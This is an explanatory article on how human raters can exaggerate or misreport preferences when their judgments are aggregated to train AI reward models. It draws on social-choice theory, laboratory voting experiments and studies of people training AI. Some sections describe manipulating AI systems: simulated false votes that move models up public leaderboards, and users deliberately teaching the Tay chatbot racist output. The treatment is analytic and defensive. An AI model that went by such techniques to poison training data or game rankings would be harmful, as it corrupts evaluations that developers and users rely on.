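More poor responses make the lie more effective. If the options include a second shade of green that everyone also dislikes, the honest totals are 13 for blue and 12 for red. A single red supporter can reduce blue to 11 by putting it below both greens. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce near-duplicates, such as paraphrases of the same answer, which would give a dishonest rater more responses to place between her favourite and its rival.

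Still, this kind of lie is harder than writing a 10 instead of a 7. The rater has to know which response is the main rival and see it paired with worse ones. She also has to choose a response she thinks is worse, and if the difference is obvious, she might fail a test question. A paid rater who sees a few unrelated pairs per prompt has little opportunity to do this.

Many prominent developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the model, according to Halpern and colleagues. This method, known as the Copeland rule, ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win. The red supporters' lie would fail under this rule, because blue would still beat green by three votes to two. But the rule discards the size of each majority, which loses more information about how people feel.

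### Ties and invented preferences

Comparisons that don't allow ties force raters to choose one option. Allowing ties lets raters report that they have no preference, but they can lose influence by doing so. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (Fang, 2026) gives the example of a three-person committee that uses the Borda count to choose two of three proposals for a final vote. One member likes proposals a and b equally and likes c least. The second ranks them b, c, a, and the third ranks them c, a, b.

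If the first member reports her tie between a and b, b gets 3.5 points, c gets 3 and a gets 2.5, so b and c advance. If she claims to prefer a to b, all three get 3 points, and a and b advance under the committee's fixed order for breaking ties. She likes that result better, so she gains by inventing a preference. Fang calls this "strategic polarization". The example depends on a three-way tie and a tie-breaking order that favors a and b, so it shows that the incentive can exist but not how common it is.

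Fang proposes a condition called face-monotonicity to rule this out. If voters replace some of their strict preferences with ties, the group's ranking may gain ties too, but it may not gain a strict preference or reverse an existing one. Suppose that voters can submit any ranking except complete indifference, and that the group's ranking can also be anything except complete indifference. With three or more options, no rule can then meet Fang's condition while treating voters equally and adopting any ranking they all share.

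The proof treats the possible rankings as a geometric shape, which for three options is a circle where each step adds or removes a tie. Averaging rankings on a circle is like averaging compass directions, where north and south have no natural midpoint. Single-peaked preferences exclude some of the rankings, which turns the circle into a line. Fang shows that for three options, taking the median along this line meets the condition.

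### Graded comparisons reopen the question

Graded comparisons make exaggeration possible again. Suppose a developer counts "slightly better" as one vote, "better" as two and "much better" as three. In the five-rater example, honest answers give A two votes out of six, or 33%. If the fifth rater says "much better", A gets three out of seven, or 43%. If the other four then do the same for B, A gets three out of 15, or 20%, the same as in a plain vote.

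The top of the scale limits how far anyone can exaggerate. It also puts a rater who prefers A by 6 points in the same category as one who prefers it by 3, so the scale records sincere differences in intensity only up to that limit. Neither effect changes the system if the developer discards the grades before training, as is usual, though raters who don't know this may still exaggerate.

### The price of a strategyproof method

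Kleine Buening and colleagues study a setting in which each rater makes many comparisons and the developer fits a separate model to each rater's answers. They assume that a rater's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, so the fitted weights show how much the rater cares about each feature. The developer wants the system that benefits the raters most on average.

Their simplest example has two raters and two features, which could be accuracy and warmth. Response A has half a unit of each, and response B has three quarters of a unit of accuracy and no warmth. Rater 1 cares only about accuracy and rater 2 only about warmth. If both report honestly, A totals 1 and B totals 0.75, so A wins. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises her real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75.

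To tell this lie through comparisons, she always picks the colder of two equally accurate responses. She has no preference between them, so an honest rater could have made any one of these choices, but the pattern is false. When the warmer response is slightly more accurate, she has to choose the one she likes less to keep up the lie.

A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to help whichever rater benefits least. Rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth, so response A appears to give her no benefit and the method switches to B.

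In the worst-case example, one rater gains almost nothing by lying but leaves everyone else with a worse result. She slightly prefers response B, while all the others prefer A. B also has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. She pretends to care about it as much as the method allows, and B wins. The example gives her unusual power, because the other raters' preferences are so weak that together they only equal the strongest preference one person can claim.

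Preventing manipulation completely can also greatly reduce the average benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of raters, so five raters could get as little as a fifth. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which implies that if a voting rule can choose among three or more options and no voter can ever gain by lying, one voter must decide every outcome.

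Suppose five raters each have a different favourite response, and all five consider a sixth response almost as good as their favourite and everything else worthless. The sixth response would satisfy everyone, but a rater with the power to decide will choose her own favourite, which benefits only her. Picking that rater at random doesn't help. Restricting the choice to two options fixed in advance doesn't help either, since both may be bad. In groups that mostly agree, letting one rater decide may do very little harm, so the bound doesn't describe a typical loss.

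### A median of fitted preferences

To get around this bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and propose a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. For each rater, the method computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), which is the set of feature weights that best explains the rater's answers, along with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature across raters. Because the individual weights are uncertain, this gives a range of plausible medians. The method is "pessimistic" because it chooses the system that performs best if the true medians are the least favourable ones in that range.

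The main extra assumption is that the developer can adjust every feature independently. The best system then has as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of each feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median matters, and a rater can't change that sign by exaggerating a like or dislike.

In practice, features often conflict. An answer can't be both very short and exhaustive, and a warm tone adds words. When the developer has to trade one feature against another, the sizes of the weights matter again, and the argument for honesty no longer works.

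Even with this assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates weights from a limited number of noisy answers, so a weak liking for warmth could by chance look like a dislike, and a rater might exaggerate to guard against that. The limit on what she can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so halving that limit takes four times as many comparisons. Her comparisons also have to cover everything the system might do, since a lie could push the system in any direction.

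Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the result approaches the best possible average benefit as the number of raters grows, provided each rater makes enough comparisons. This also requires the median weight to approach the mean weight, which happens when opinions are spread roughly symmetrically. If 80% of raters instead have a weight of −1 on some feature and 20% have a weight of 6, the mean is 0.4 and the median is −1 no matter how many raters take part, so the method can fail the same minority that a plain vote fails.

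### When ordinary training is strategyproof

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that ordinary pooled training, which fits one model to everyone's comparisons, is strategyproof under certain conditions. Preferences must again be weighted sums of known features. Raters must always choose the response that ranks higher under the preferences they report. The finished system must face the same mix of pairs as the raters did and choose between the responses in each pair with the fitted probabilities.

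Under these conditions, each person gets the same average benefit as under a lottery that picks a rater at random for each pair and follows her choice. In the five-rater example, both the lottery and the fitted model pick A 20% of the time. A rater's answer matters only when the lottery picks her, so naming the response she likes less can only hurt her. Claiming a stronger preference has no effect, because the lottery uses only her choice.

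Whether lying helps a rater depends on how the system uses the scores, so this need not contradict the example with red, blue and green, in which two people changed the winner by lying. The table shows how often a fitted model would make each choice.

| Choice | Everyone honest | Red supporters lie |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 100% | 78% |

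Suppose a red supporter values red at 2, blue at 1 and green at 0. If the system faces the three pairs equally often, the lie gets her red instead of blue more often, but it also gets her green more often, and her average benefit falls from 1.47 to 1.33. But if the system always gives its highest-scoring response, she never sees green, and the lie raises her benefit from 1 to 2 by changing the answer from blue to red.

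AI training usually resembles the second case more than the first, because it favours high-scoring responses. The more strongly developers optimize for high scores, the less a rater loses by lying about poor responses. The guarantee therefore probably offers little protection for a heavily optimized system, even if its raters always choose consistently.

The guarantee also fails when raters waver. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater always gains by answering as if her preferences were stronger than they are. There is no best amount of exaggeration, because exaggerating slightly more always helps her slightly more. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume this kind of wavering, which is why the two papers don't conflict. Their raters can manipulate how often they pick each response, whereas raters who never waver can only choose which one to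 pick.

Raters who already choose consistently gain little by exaggerating. In the five-rater example, always picking A adds 2.4 percentage points to A's share if the fifth rater prefers it by 2 points, but only 0.05 if she prefers it by 6. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, every rater always picks the response they really prefer. Most developers would probably be happy with that, since it is what they asked for, but they would learn nothing about how strong the preferences are.

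Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss can leave the lottery with an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total benefit. The worst cases arise when a small group very strongly prefers one option and a large majority weakly prefers the other. They measure benefit relative to choosing at random. By that measure, the lottery achieves 60% of the best possible result in the five-rater example when the fifth rater's gap is 2, and does worse than choosing at random when the gap is 6.

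This is consistent with the 1/k bound, which is an upper limit on what any strategyproof method can guarantee, so a particular method can do worse. The two papers also measure benefit differently. When benefit is measured relative to random choice, one group's losses can cancel another's gains and leave a total close to zero.

Wojtowicz and colleagues checked how much the lottery would lose in practice, using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. The loss was limited, and the worst case didn't arise in any of the four datasets. In the kidney and food data, people's preferences mostly agreed in direction and differed in strength. The 2,387 people in the language model data disagreed more about direction, and both ordinary training and the lottery left some of them worse off than random choice would have.

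These results are encouraging for developers who rely on plain comparisons, but they can't show how much information about the strength of people's preferences the format loses. Wojtowicz and colleagues had to estimate that strength from each person's own choices, using the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who always picked a response they only slightly preferred would therefore look like someone with strong preferences.

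## Laboratory votes in which numbers are averaged

A rater's real opinion is hidden, so nobody can tell from a score of 1 how far she exaggerated. Economists avoid this problem in experiments by assigning each participant an ideal result and paying her more the closer the group's result is to it. They then know what an honest report would be and which report would have earned the most. They can also run the same task under another aggregation rule, which helps to separate exaggeration from the way participants use the scale.

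### One number between 0 and 20

In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018), students in Milan played in groups of 21. Each student received a number from 0 to 20 and then chose a number in the same range. The computer averaged the 21 choices, and each student earned 20 points minus the distance between the average and the number she had received. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned voting or parties.

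Suppose a student receives a 5 and the other 20 choices average 10. If she chooses 5, the group's average is 9.76. If she chooses 0, it is 9.52, and she earns about a quarter of a point more. A point was worth 15 cents, so exaggerating would earn her less than 4 cents extra, and only if the experimenters later drew that round for payment.

Many students exaggerated. In the main version, 84 students knew that each number from 0 to 20 belonged to exactly one person in the group. In 44.4% of choices, they picked the end of the scale on their own side, as the equilibrium predicts. Only 8.9% of choices were honest, meaning they matched the student's own number, and random choices would have matched about 5% of the time. These figures leave out students who received 0, 10 or 20, because their honest and strategic choices are the same. In a second version, another 84 students knew only their own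 number, and the results were nearly the same: 44% of choices were at the end of the scale and 8.2% were honest.

Only 53% of the choices fit either description, or 63% if near misses of one point count. Confusion probably explains some of the rest. In the first five rounds, students also guessed the average of the others' choices. A substantial share of those who guessed 10 still chose a number in the middle, and some chose the opposite end of the scale, which could only move the result away from their own number.

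Students near the middle of the scale exaggerated least. Those who received 8, 9, 11 or 12 chose the end of the scale 23% of the time, compared with 58% for those within three points of either end. The two groups had similar expectations about the average, so something else must explain the gap. One possibility is that exaggerating is riskier near the middle. A student with a 9 who chooses 0 pushes the result the wrong way if the others average 8, while a student with a 2 who chooses 0 almost certainly pushes it the right way. The student with the 9 also has to move nine points from her own number instead of two, which may feel like a bigger distortion. This evidence suggests that moderate raters may exaggerate less, although they have the most room to do so.

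### What feedback teaches

The students played 25 rounds in five phases. In the first phase, they received a new number each round and saw no results. In each of the next three, they kept one number for five rounds and saw the average after each. In the last phase, they again received a new number each round but still saw the results.

Without feedback, only about a quarter of choices went to the end of the scale, and this share didn't grow over the five rounds, so the students apparently learned very little from repeating the task. Once they could see results, the share averaged about 49% over the four remaining phases of the main version. Among students who knew only their own number, it rose from 30% in the first two rounds with feedback to 51% in the last two rounds of that phase, and from 39% to 60% in the following phase.

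Feedback is especially useful when reports are averaged. A participant who knows the average, the size of the group and her own report can work out the total of the others' reports, and from that her best reply. She can also skip the arithmetic and choose a lower number whenever the average is higher than she wants.

Some of this learning did not carry over to new numbers. When students who knew only their own number moved to a new one, they exaggerated less at first, then gradually more again. They may have learned which choice worked for one number without understanding why. But in the last phase, when the number changed every round, they exaggerated about as often as in the earlier phases with feedback. This matters for raters because they face a different response each time.

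The students were also unusually well prepared. Most were studying economics, and nearly half of the students in the main version had taken a course in game theory. De Sinopoli and colleagues found that students who had taken such a course exaggerated more often, so typical raters might exaggerate less.

### Dividing a budget

Voters have more trouble finding the best exaggeration when a budget has several items. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, asked 120 students in Karlsruhe, in groups of five, to divide 100 units among three projects. Each student received an ideal division, such as 20, 20 and 60, and earned more the closer the group's division came to it. The students made 2,880 decisions, which produced 576 group results, half of them by averaging.

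With five people in a group, one person can move the average for each project by up to 20 units. Not one of the 288 results under the mean matched the result that honest reports would have produced. Honest reports made up 6.2% of individual decisions. They became rarer with practice, falling from 21% in the first round with each set of ideals to 2% in the fifth when students knew only their own ideal. (The last two figures leave out one role in which honesty was the best strategy.)

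About 36% of decisions under the mean matched the equilibrium exactly, which usually meant giving all 100 units to the project that a student most wanted to fund. Students did worse when the best report was less obvious. In one of the four sets of ideals, one student wanted to give the projects 30, 15 and 55. In equilibrium she gives everything to the first project, although the natural exaggeration would be to give everything to the third. Three others already do that, which brings the third project's average to 60, above the 55 she wanted, even if she gives it nothing. With that set of ideals, only 11% of decisions matched the equilibrium, although 28% were the best reply to the previous round. Raters who score a response on several connected qualities could face a similar problem.

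In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) had already tested averaging on a single quantity, the amount of a public good, because existing theories disagreed about how much people would distort their votes. Puppe and Rollmann cite that experiment as agreeing with their own finding that people vote for extremes when the best strategy is easy to work out. They say the same of work by Louis, Núñez and Xefteris on trimmed means, which drop some of the highest and lowest reports and average the rest.

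Trimming limits the reward for exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Suppose five raters honestly score a response 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9, and the developer drops the lowest and highest scores. The mean of the remaining three is 5.67. If the rater who gave a 4 reports 0 instead, the developer drops her 0 and keeps the 2, and the mean falls to 5. That is closer to the 4 she wanted, but no other report from her would lower it further.

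### Honest reports are rare under the median too

In a third version of the Milan experiment, 84 students played the same game with the median instead of the mean. With 21 people and these payments, the median is strategyproof. Few of the students chose honestly, but their choices were less concentrated at the ends of the scale than under the mean, which suggests that most of the extreme choices under the mean were a response to the rule rather than a habit.

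| Task | Rule | Reports that matched the assigned ideal |
|---|---|---|
| One number, groups of 21 | Mean | 8.9% |
| One number, groups of 21 | Median | 19.6% |
| Three projects, groups of five | Mean | 6.2% |
| Three projects, groups of five | Normalized median | 19.0% |

The normalized median in the last row takes the median for each project and scales the three medians up or down until they add up to 100. This scaling lets a student gain by misreporting. In one set of ideals, the medians of the honest reports are 10, 10 and 60, which scale up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. A student who wants 20, 20 and 60 can report 35, 35 and 30. That changes the medians to 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to what she wants. But none of the students in this position found this strategy, so the strategy can't explain why honest reports were so rare.

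A better explanation is that a strategyproof rule guarantees only that an honest report does at least as well as a false one, and most of the time they do equally well. If the median is 10, a student with a 14 gets the same result whether she chooses 14, 17 or 20. In the first phase with feedback, 19% of choices in Milan matched the student's own number. Another 49% differed from it but were on the same side of the previous result. If the result had stayed the same, these choices would have earned just as much as honest ones.

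This also explains why practice didn't help. A student who exaggerates under the mean can see the average move her way, but under the median, honest and careless choices usually earn the same, so the results give her no reason to change. The share of honest choices stayed between 17% and 23% throughout the 25 rounds, and in Karlsruhe it fell over time.

Students were more honest when they could see that their report mattered. Each set of ideals in Karlsruhe had one student whose ideal was central to the result. When everyone knew all five ideals, these students reported honestly 42% of the time and the others 19% of the time. Across all rounds, about 60% of decisions were best replies if everyone else was honest, though most of those decisions were not honest themselves. Some students wrote afterwards that they had tried to irritate the others.

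A developer who switches from the mean to the median therefore removes the reward for exaggeration, but doesn't ensure that each score accurately records what the rater thinks. For that, raters need some reason to be precise, such as a sense of duty, an interest in the task or a payment that depends on accuracy.

### Which rule gave better results

Careless reports can also distort the median. Suppose the last result in Milan was 13. The 13 students with numbers from 0 to 12 all wanted a lower result, and each could safely report any number below 13 if the others didn't change their reports. But if all 13 report 5 or less, the new median is at most 5, which is far too low for the students with 11 and 12. In the main version, honest reports would have produced a median of 10 every time. Instead, the median moved up and down, while the mean settled close to 10.

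The mean had an advantage in that experiment because the students' numbers were spread evenly, so exaggerations on either side cancelled out. The median did better in the budget experiment, where the ideals were less balanced. Students there earned an average of 39 units per round under the normalized median and 33 under the mean, with 100 units worth one euro. When everyone knew all the ideals, the averages were further apart, at 43 and 34.

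The payment formula probably contributed to that gap. A student earned 200 units if the group's division matched her ideal exactly, but only 64 if the differences across the three projects added up to 10. Small improvements near a student's ideal therefore raised her payment a lot, and the median was more likely than the mean to match the central student's ideal exactly. Puppe and Rollmann also compared the rules by total distance from everyone's ideals, which doesn't give exact matches this advantage. The median still did better, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

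### Rankings are harder to manipulate

Submitting a false ranking requires more information and carries more risk than giving an extreme score, as Kube and Puppe (2008) found with the Borda count in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*. In their experiment, three people each ranked four options, which received 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of rank. One person, the informed voter, knew the preferences of the other two, who knew only their own.

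The informed voter earned 14 units if option a won, 9 for b, 3 for c and nothing for d. A unit was worth 30 cents. If the other two were honest, her ranking decided between a and b:

| Informed voter's ranking | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: a, b, c, d | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Second choice put last: a, d, c, b | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Second choice put first: b, a, c, d | 8 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

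Putting b last would earn her five more units, or 1.50 euros. But a would then lead by only one point, so if one of the others made a mistake, c could win, and she would lose six units compared with the honest result.

When the informed voters had to act without seeing the others' votes, only 11% in one version and 17% in another submitted a ranking that would have made a win. When they could see the votes first, they submitted a false ranking in 50% and 52% of the cases where it would help. The two versions divided the money differently among the three people, but this made little difference, so concern for fairness probably wasn't what held them back.

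Few of the others were honest, though. Only 31% of all the informed voters' rankings were sincere. Among those who couldn't see the votes, 47% did the opposite of exaggerating and ranked b above their real favourite. Many said they wanted to avoid ending up with c or d. A reward model trained on such rankings would learn that these people liked b best.

People also submitted false rankings when they had nothing to gain. Kube and Puppe ran another version in which nobody knew anything about the others' preferences. Among people given the same preferences as the two uninformed voters in the main experiment, about 73% were honest, much the same as in that experiment. They suggest that people who have taken the trouble to come to a laboratory want to do something more interesting than copy out the preferences on their screen. This may also explain some of the dishonest reports under the median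 and some of the reports under the mean that look strategic.

The difference between the Borda count and averaging is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Each person in the Borda experiment was the informed voter only once, and nobody learned the results until the end. The fairest comparison is therefore with the first phase in Milan, when students also had no feedback and went to the end of the scale in about 25% of choices. Rankings still seem somewhat less prone to exaggeration, but much of the exaggeration under the mean appeared only after students received feedback.

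### Voters with opinions of their own

Students in a laboratory have no personal stake in the number they receive. A student who sees a 5 on the screen and chooses 0 is hardly lying, since the instructions ask only for a number. A rater, however, is asked for her opinion, so she answers falsely if she gives a 0 to a response she thinks deserves a 5. Laboratory experiments can show whether people are able to find a profitable exaggeration and will use it when honesty isn't at stake. They provide much less evidence about whether the same people would misstate a view they hold.

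A field experiment by Rollmann, in *Voting over Resource Allocation*, comes closer to that situation. In July 2017 she invited 510 students in Karlsruhe, divided into 30 groups of 17, to vote by email. Each group decided how to split a donation of 100 euros between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Half the groups used the mean and half the median. The students voted once, saw no earlier results and received no payment. Both projects were real, and the students could use them.

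Seventy-four students voted under the mean and 66 under the median. Rollmann had expected more extreme votes under the mean but found no significant difference in how the votes were spread. Under the mean, 12 students gave everything to one project, and nine of them said they really wanted this. Only five of the 74 (about 7%) said they had not voted for their true preference. Four of those five had moved their vote in the direction that would help them, given the result they expected. Under the median, where exaggeration is much less useful, six of the 66 said they had not voted truthfully.

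These numbers are far below the laboratory ones. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, conclude that strategic behaviour is much less common in the field than experiments suggest. People may be reluctant to admit to exaggerating, and with so few voters a moderate difference between the rules could go unnoticed. But the votes and the voters' own accounts both suggest that there was little exaggeration.

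Rollmann estimates that 81% of voters whose votes were averaged overestimated how much their vote changed the result, so a belief that one vote was too small to matter doesn't explain why they held back. Nor does the lack of feedback fully explain their honesty. In the first phase in Milan, before students had seen any results, about a quarter of choices went to the end of the scale when votes were averaged. Only three of the 74 field voters went that far against their real preference. Unlike the Milan students, the field voters had a real opinion to express and no money riding on the outcome. Either difference could account for their honesty, and the experiments don't separate the two.

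Most raters resemble the field voters more than the laboratory students. They judge something real, rarely see how others scored it, and earn nothing when the average moves toward the result they want. If they behave like the field voters, they should rarely exaggerate deliberately, even when their scores are averaged. Exaggeration could become more common if someone explained to them how the scores are combined, since the laboratory students needed only a few rounds of results to work it out.

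None of these experiments had more than 21 people in a group, so they can't show directly what happens when thousands of raters contribute to one system. The Milan students exaggerated for a few cents, which suggests that having little influence doesn't deter people from exaggerating when there is no penalty for it. A large pool of raters may still offer protection, because a rater among thousands usually can't see the result move when she changes her report, as a participant in a group of five can. She therefore has no way to learn by trial and error that exaggeration works.

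## What people do when they know a system learns from them

Participants in the voting experiments knew that a computer would combine their reports, but they weren't teaching it anything. In newer experiments, researchers test whether people choose differently when told that an AI system will learn from their choices.

Several of these experiments use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. People often reject offers below about 30% of the total because they find them unfair, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer.

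### Turning down money to teach an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, asked 213 people online to respond to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told about half the participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and reminded them with a picture of a webcam in every round. The rest heard nothing about training.

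Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3) than those who did not. The gap, estimated from the test statistics, was about a third of a standard deviation. The two groups accepted offers of $4 or more equally often. However, participants received only 5% of what they earned in one randomly drawn round, so turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

A second experiment, with 335 people, added a group who knew that only other participants would meet the AI they trained. This group had nothing to gain from a fairer AI, but they rejected unfair offers as often as the group who expected to meet the AI themselves. Both groups differed from the comparison group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, about twice the gap in the first experiment.

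Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same pattern across five experiments. They invited participants back to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their answers this time. Those who had trained an AI earlier still behaved differently from those who hadn't. The researchers think the new behaviour had become a habit.

### Strategy or instinct

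People also rejected low offers when training an AI they would never meet, even though doing so could not get them better offers later. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a further version in which participants learned that nobody in the study would meet the AI. The results were again very similar.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) describes three experiments in which fairness and profit conflicted. Participants responded to offers, and an AI would learn from their responses. In a later session, the participants or other people would make offers to that AI. Accepting low offers would have earned a participant money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from her later, but participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on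 calculation.

That seems right as far as money is concerned, but someone who cares more about fairness than about a few cents could also have rejected the offers deliberately. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool suggests that the experiment may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without any thought about the consequences. The webcam picture may also have played a part, since people often behave better when they feel watched.

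Many people also pay little attention to what a developer tells them about training. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants could agree to train an AI and could read how it would use their data. Most agreed, and most didn't read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. A longer explanation had about the same effect as a short one. Participants chose whether to read the explanation, so those who did may already have cared more about fairness. But if the explanation caused the difference, a consent form that mentions averaging would tempt only the few raters who read it to exaggerate.

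None of this is exaggeration. A participant can only accept or reject an offer, so her answer doesn't show how strongly she objects to it. Her rejection may also be sincere. When an AI is learning from her, turning down $3 costs her a few cents but may make the AI fairer, and she can want that combination even if she would otherwise have taken the $3.

### One trainer among a hundred

The ultimatum experiments did not specify how the AI would learn. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) told participants how much of the training data would come from them, so their experiment comes closest to testing how people react to aggregation.

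Researchers paired students from Frankfurt and gave one member of each pair, the "dictator", 30 choices between two ways of dividing money. One option favoured the dictator and the other usually favoured her partner. An algorithm then predicted what she would choose in a 31st round, and its prediction determined about half of what the pair earned. In one version, the algorithm learned only from her 30 choices. In another, it also learned from the choices of 99 earlier participants, so hers made up 1% of the data.

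Dictators chose the selfish option more often when the algorithm pooled their data with other people's. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that pooling made people feel less responsible for the result. Pooling also reduced the effect of dictators' choices on their own final payment, but that doesn't seem to explain the change. In another version of the experiment, each dictator was the sole trainer of an algorithm that decided the payments of a different pair. These dictators couldn't influence their own final payment, yet they were no more selfish than those who trained an algorithm for themselves.

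Dictators became more selfish when 99 other people diluted their influence on the algorithm. The theory of averaging predicts that those who wanted a generous algorithm would exaggerate by becoming more generous. The result is weak evidence against the theory, because generosity could cost dictators money, while a rater loses nothing by giving an extreme score, and because each version had only about 30 dictators. But it does suggest another way that raters may react to a large pool. Someone who knows that her answers hardly count may put less effort into them instead of exaggerating them.

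### Listeners and a music recommender

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player that let people like, dislike and skip songs for free, and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random regardless of what listeners did, so any differences between groups had to come from what the researchers had told each group.

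Half the listeners expected personal recommendations at the end. The researchers told the other half that the study was meant to find out what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told a third of all the listeners that the algorithm would rely more on likes and dislikes, and another third that it would rely more on how long they listened to each song. The rest received no extra information.

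| What the researchers told listeners | Likes and dislikes per listener | Spread of listening times across songs |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes matter more | 2.9 more | About a fifth narrower (not significant) |
| Listening time matters more | 3.0 fewer | About a fifth wider (not significant) |
| You will get personal recommendations | 3.6 more | About a quarter narrower |

The baseline in the first two rows is listeners who received no extra information, and in the last row it is listeners who didn't expect recommendations. Listeners who thought likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. The message about listening time never mentioned likes, so listeners weren't just obeying instructions. Those with more to gain also seem to have responded more. Expecting recommendations led frequent users of services like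 Spotify to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, and occasional users only 1.5 more.

The spread of listening times comes closest to measuring intensity in this experiment. A listener who wants to overstate her preferences can play her favourites for longer and skip everything else sooner, which makes her listening times more varied. Listeners who thought the algorithm would use listening time seemed to do this (p = 0.06), but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Those who expected personal recommendations showed the opposite pattern, moving through the songs faster and giving more feedback, apparently to show the algorithm more of their taste.

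Most of this behavior looks like communication rather than deception. Someone who likes or dislikes twelve songs instead of six may mean every one of those ratings. But people who care about the result give more feedback, so if a developer pools likes from many users, those who click most will have the most influence, even though nobody can make a single like stronger.

Some listeners also gave false feedback. In a survey after the experiment, one wrote that they had given a thumbs up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, for fear of getting too many like them. Because the algorithm uses each answer to predict which other songs a listener will like, people can have a reason to misreport even when they have nobody to outvote. Reward models also generalize from individual ratings, so a rater who enjoys one joke but doesn't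 want an AI system to joke all the time might mark it down.

About 47% of the survey answers clearly described adapting behaviour to influence an algorithm in daily life, 28% described no such behaviour, and the rest were unclear. These figures are rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The survey question also suggested examples, such as liking a song just to get more of the same. Many of those who adapted were hiding information by browsing privately or keeping several accounts, so the share who overstate their preferences is probably much lower than 47%.

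### Votes on public leaderboards

On public leaderboards such as LMArena, people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the answer they prefer. The operators typically turn these pairwise comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. A high rank can attract customers and investors, so some voters may have a much stronger motive to misreport than a typical paid rater.

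The pairwise format doesn't prevent this. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took about 100,000 public votes on 55 models and simulated adding up to 10,000 votes designed to help one model at a time. The added votes could move 23 of the models up by more than ten places, and the largest rise was 20 places. For many models, fewer than 2,000 votes were enough for a rise of two or three places. Some of the votes that helped were on pairs that didn't include the favoured model. They worked because the fitted scores follow the Borda count, as in the earlier example where red's supporters helped it win by voting for green over blue.

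Large jumps in rank don't always mean large changes in score. Models were easiest to move up when several rivals had only slightly higher scores, because a small gain could carry them past the whole group. Training with a reward model uses scores rather than ranks, so the same number of false votes might do less damage there than on a leaderboard.

The simulations show what false votes could do but don't measure how many people cast them. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't try to change any live ranking, and their main results assume that the voter knows which models wrote the answers. The number of false votes needed also grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so the same small rise on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, might take up to 100,000 false ones.

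Political elections provide better evidence of real strategic voting. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on Kiribati, a Pacific island country that uses the Borda count for some elections, where strategic voting has been effective and common enough to document. Politicians there know their rivals and can coordinate their supporters, which scattered raters can't easily do.

To protect leaderboards, Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring voters to log in and looking for people whose votes always help the same model. Operators could also stop people from viewing many pairs without voting. These checks would make it harder for one person to manipulate a leaderboard, but a coordinated group, or someone who voted honestly most of the time, could still evade them.

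People can also deliberately spoil a system that learns from them. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recall that users set out to teach it to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. This was closer to sabotage than to exaggeration, since many of those users presumably didn't want a racist chatbot for themselves.

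### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how raters use numeric ratings and pairwise comparisons after being told that a developer will average their scores to train a reward model. Existing studies show people changing their choices or giving more feedback, but not overstating how strongly they prefer one response to another. In the ultimatum and dictator games, participants could only choose between two options, and their choices affected real payments. The listeners who expected recommendations were shaping their own music and had no reason to offset anyone else's opinion. The leaderboard study used simulated votes.

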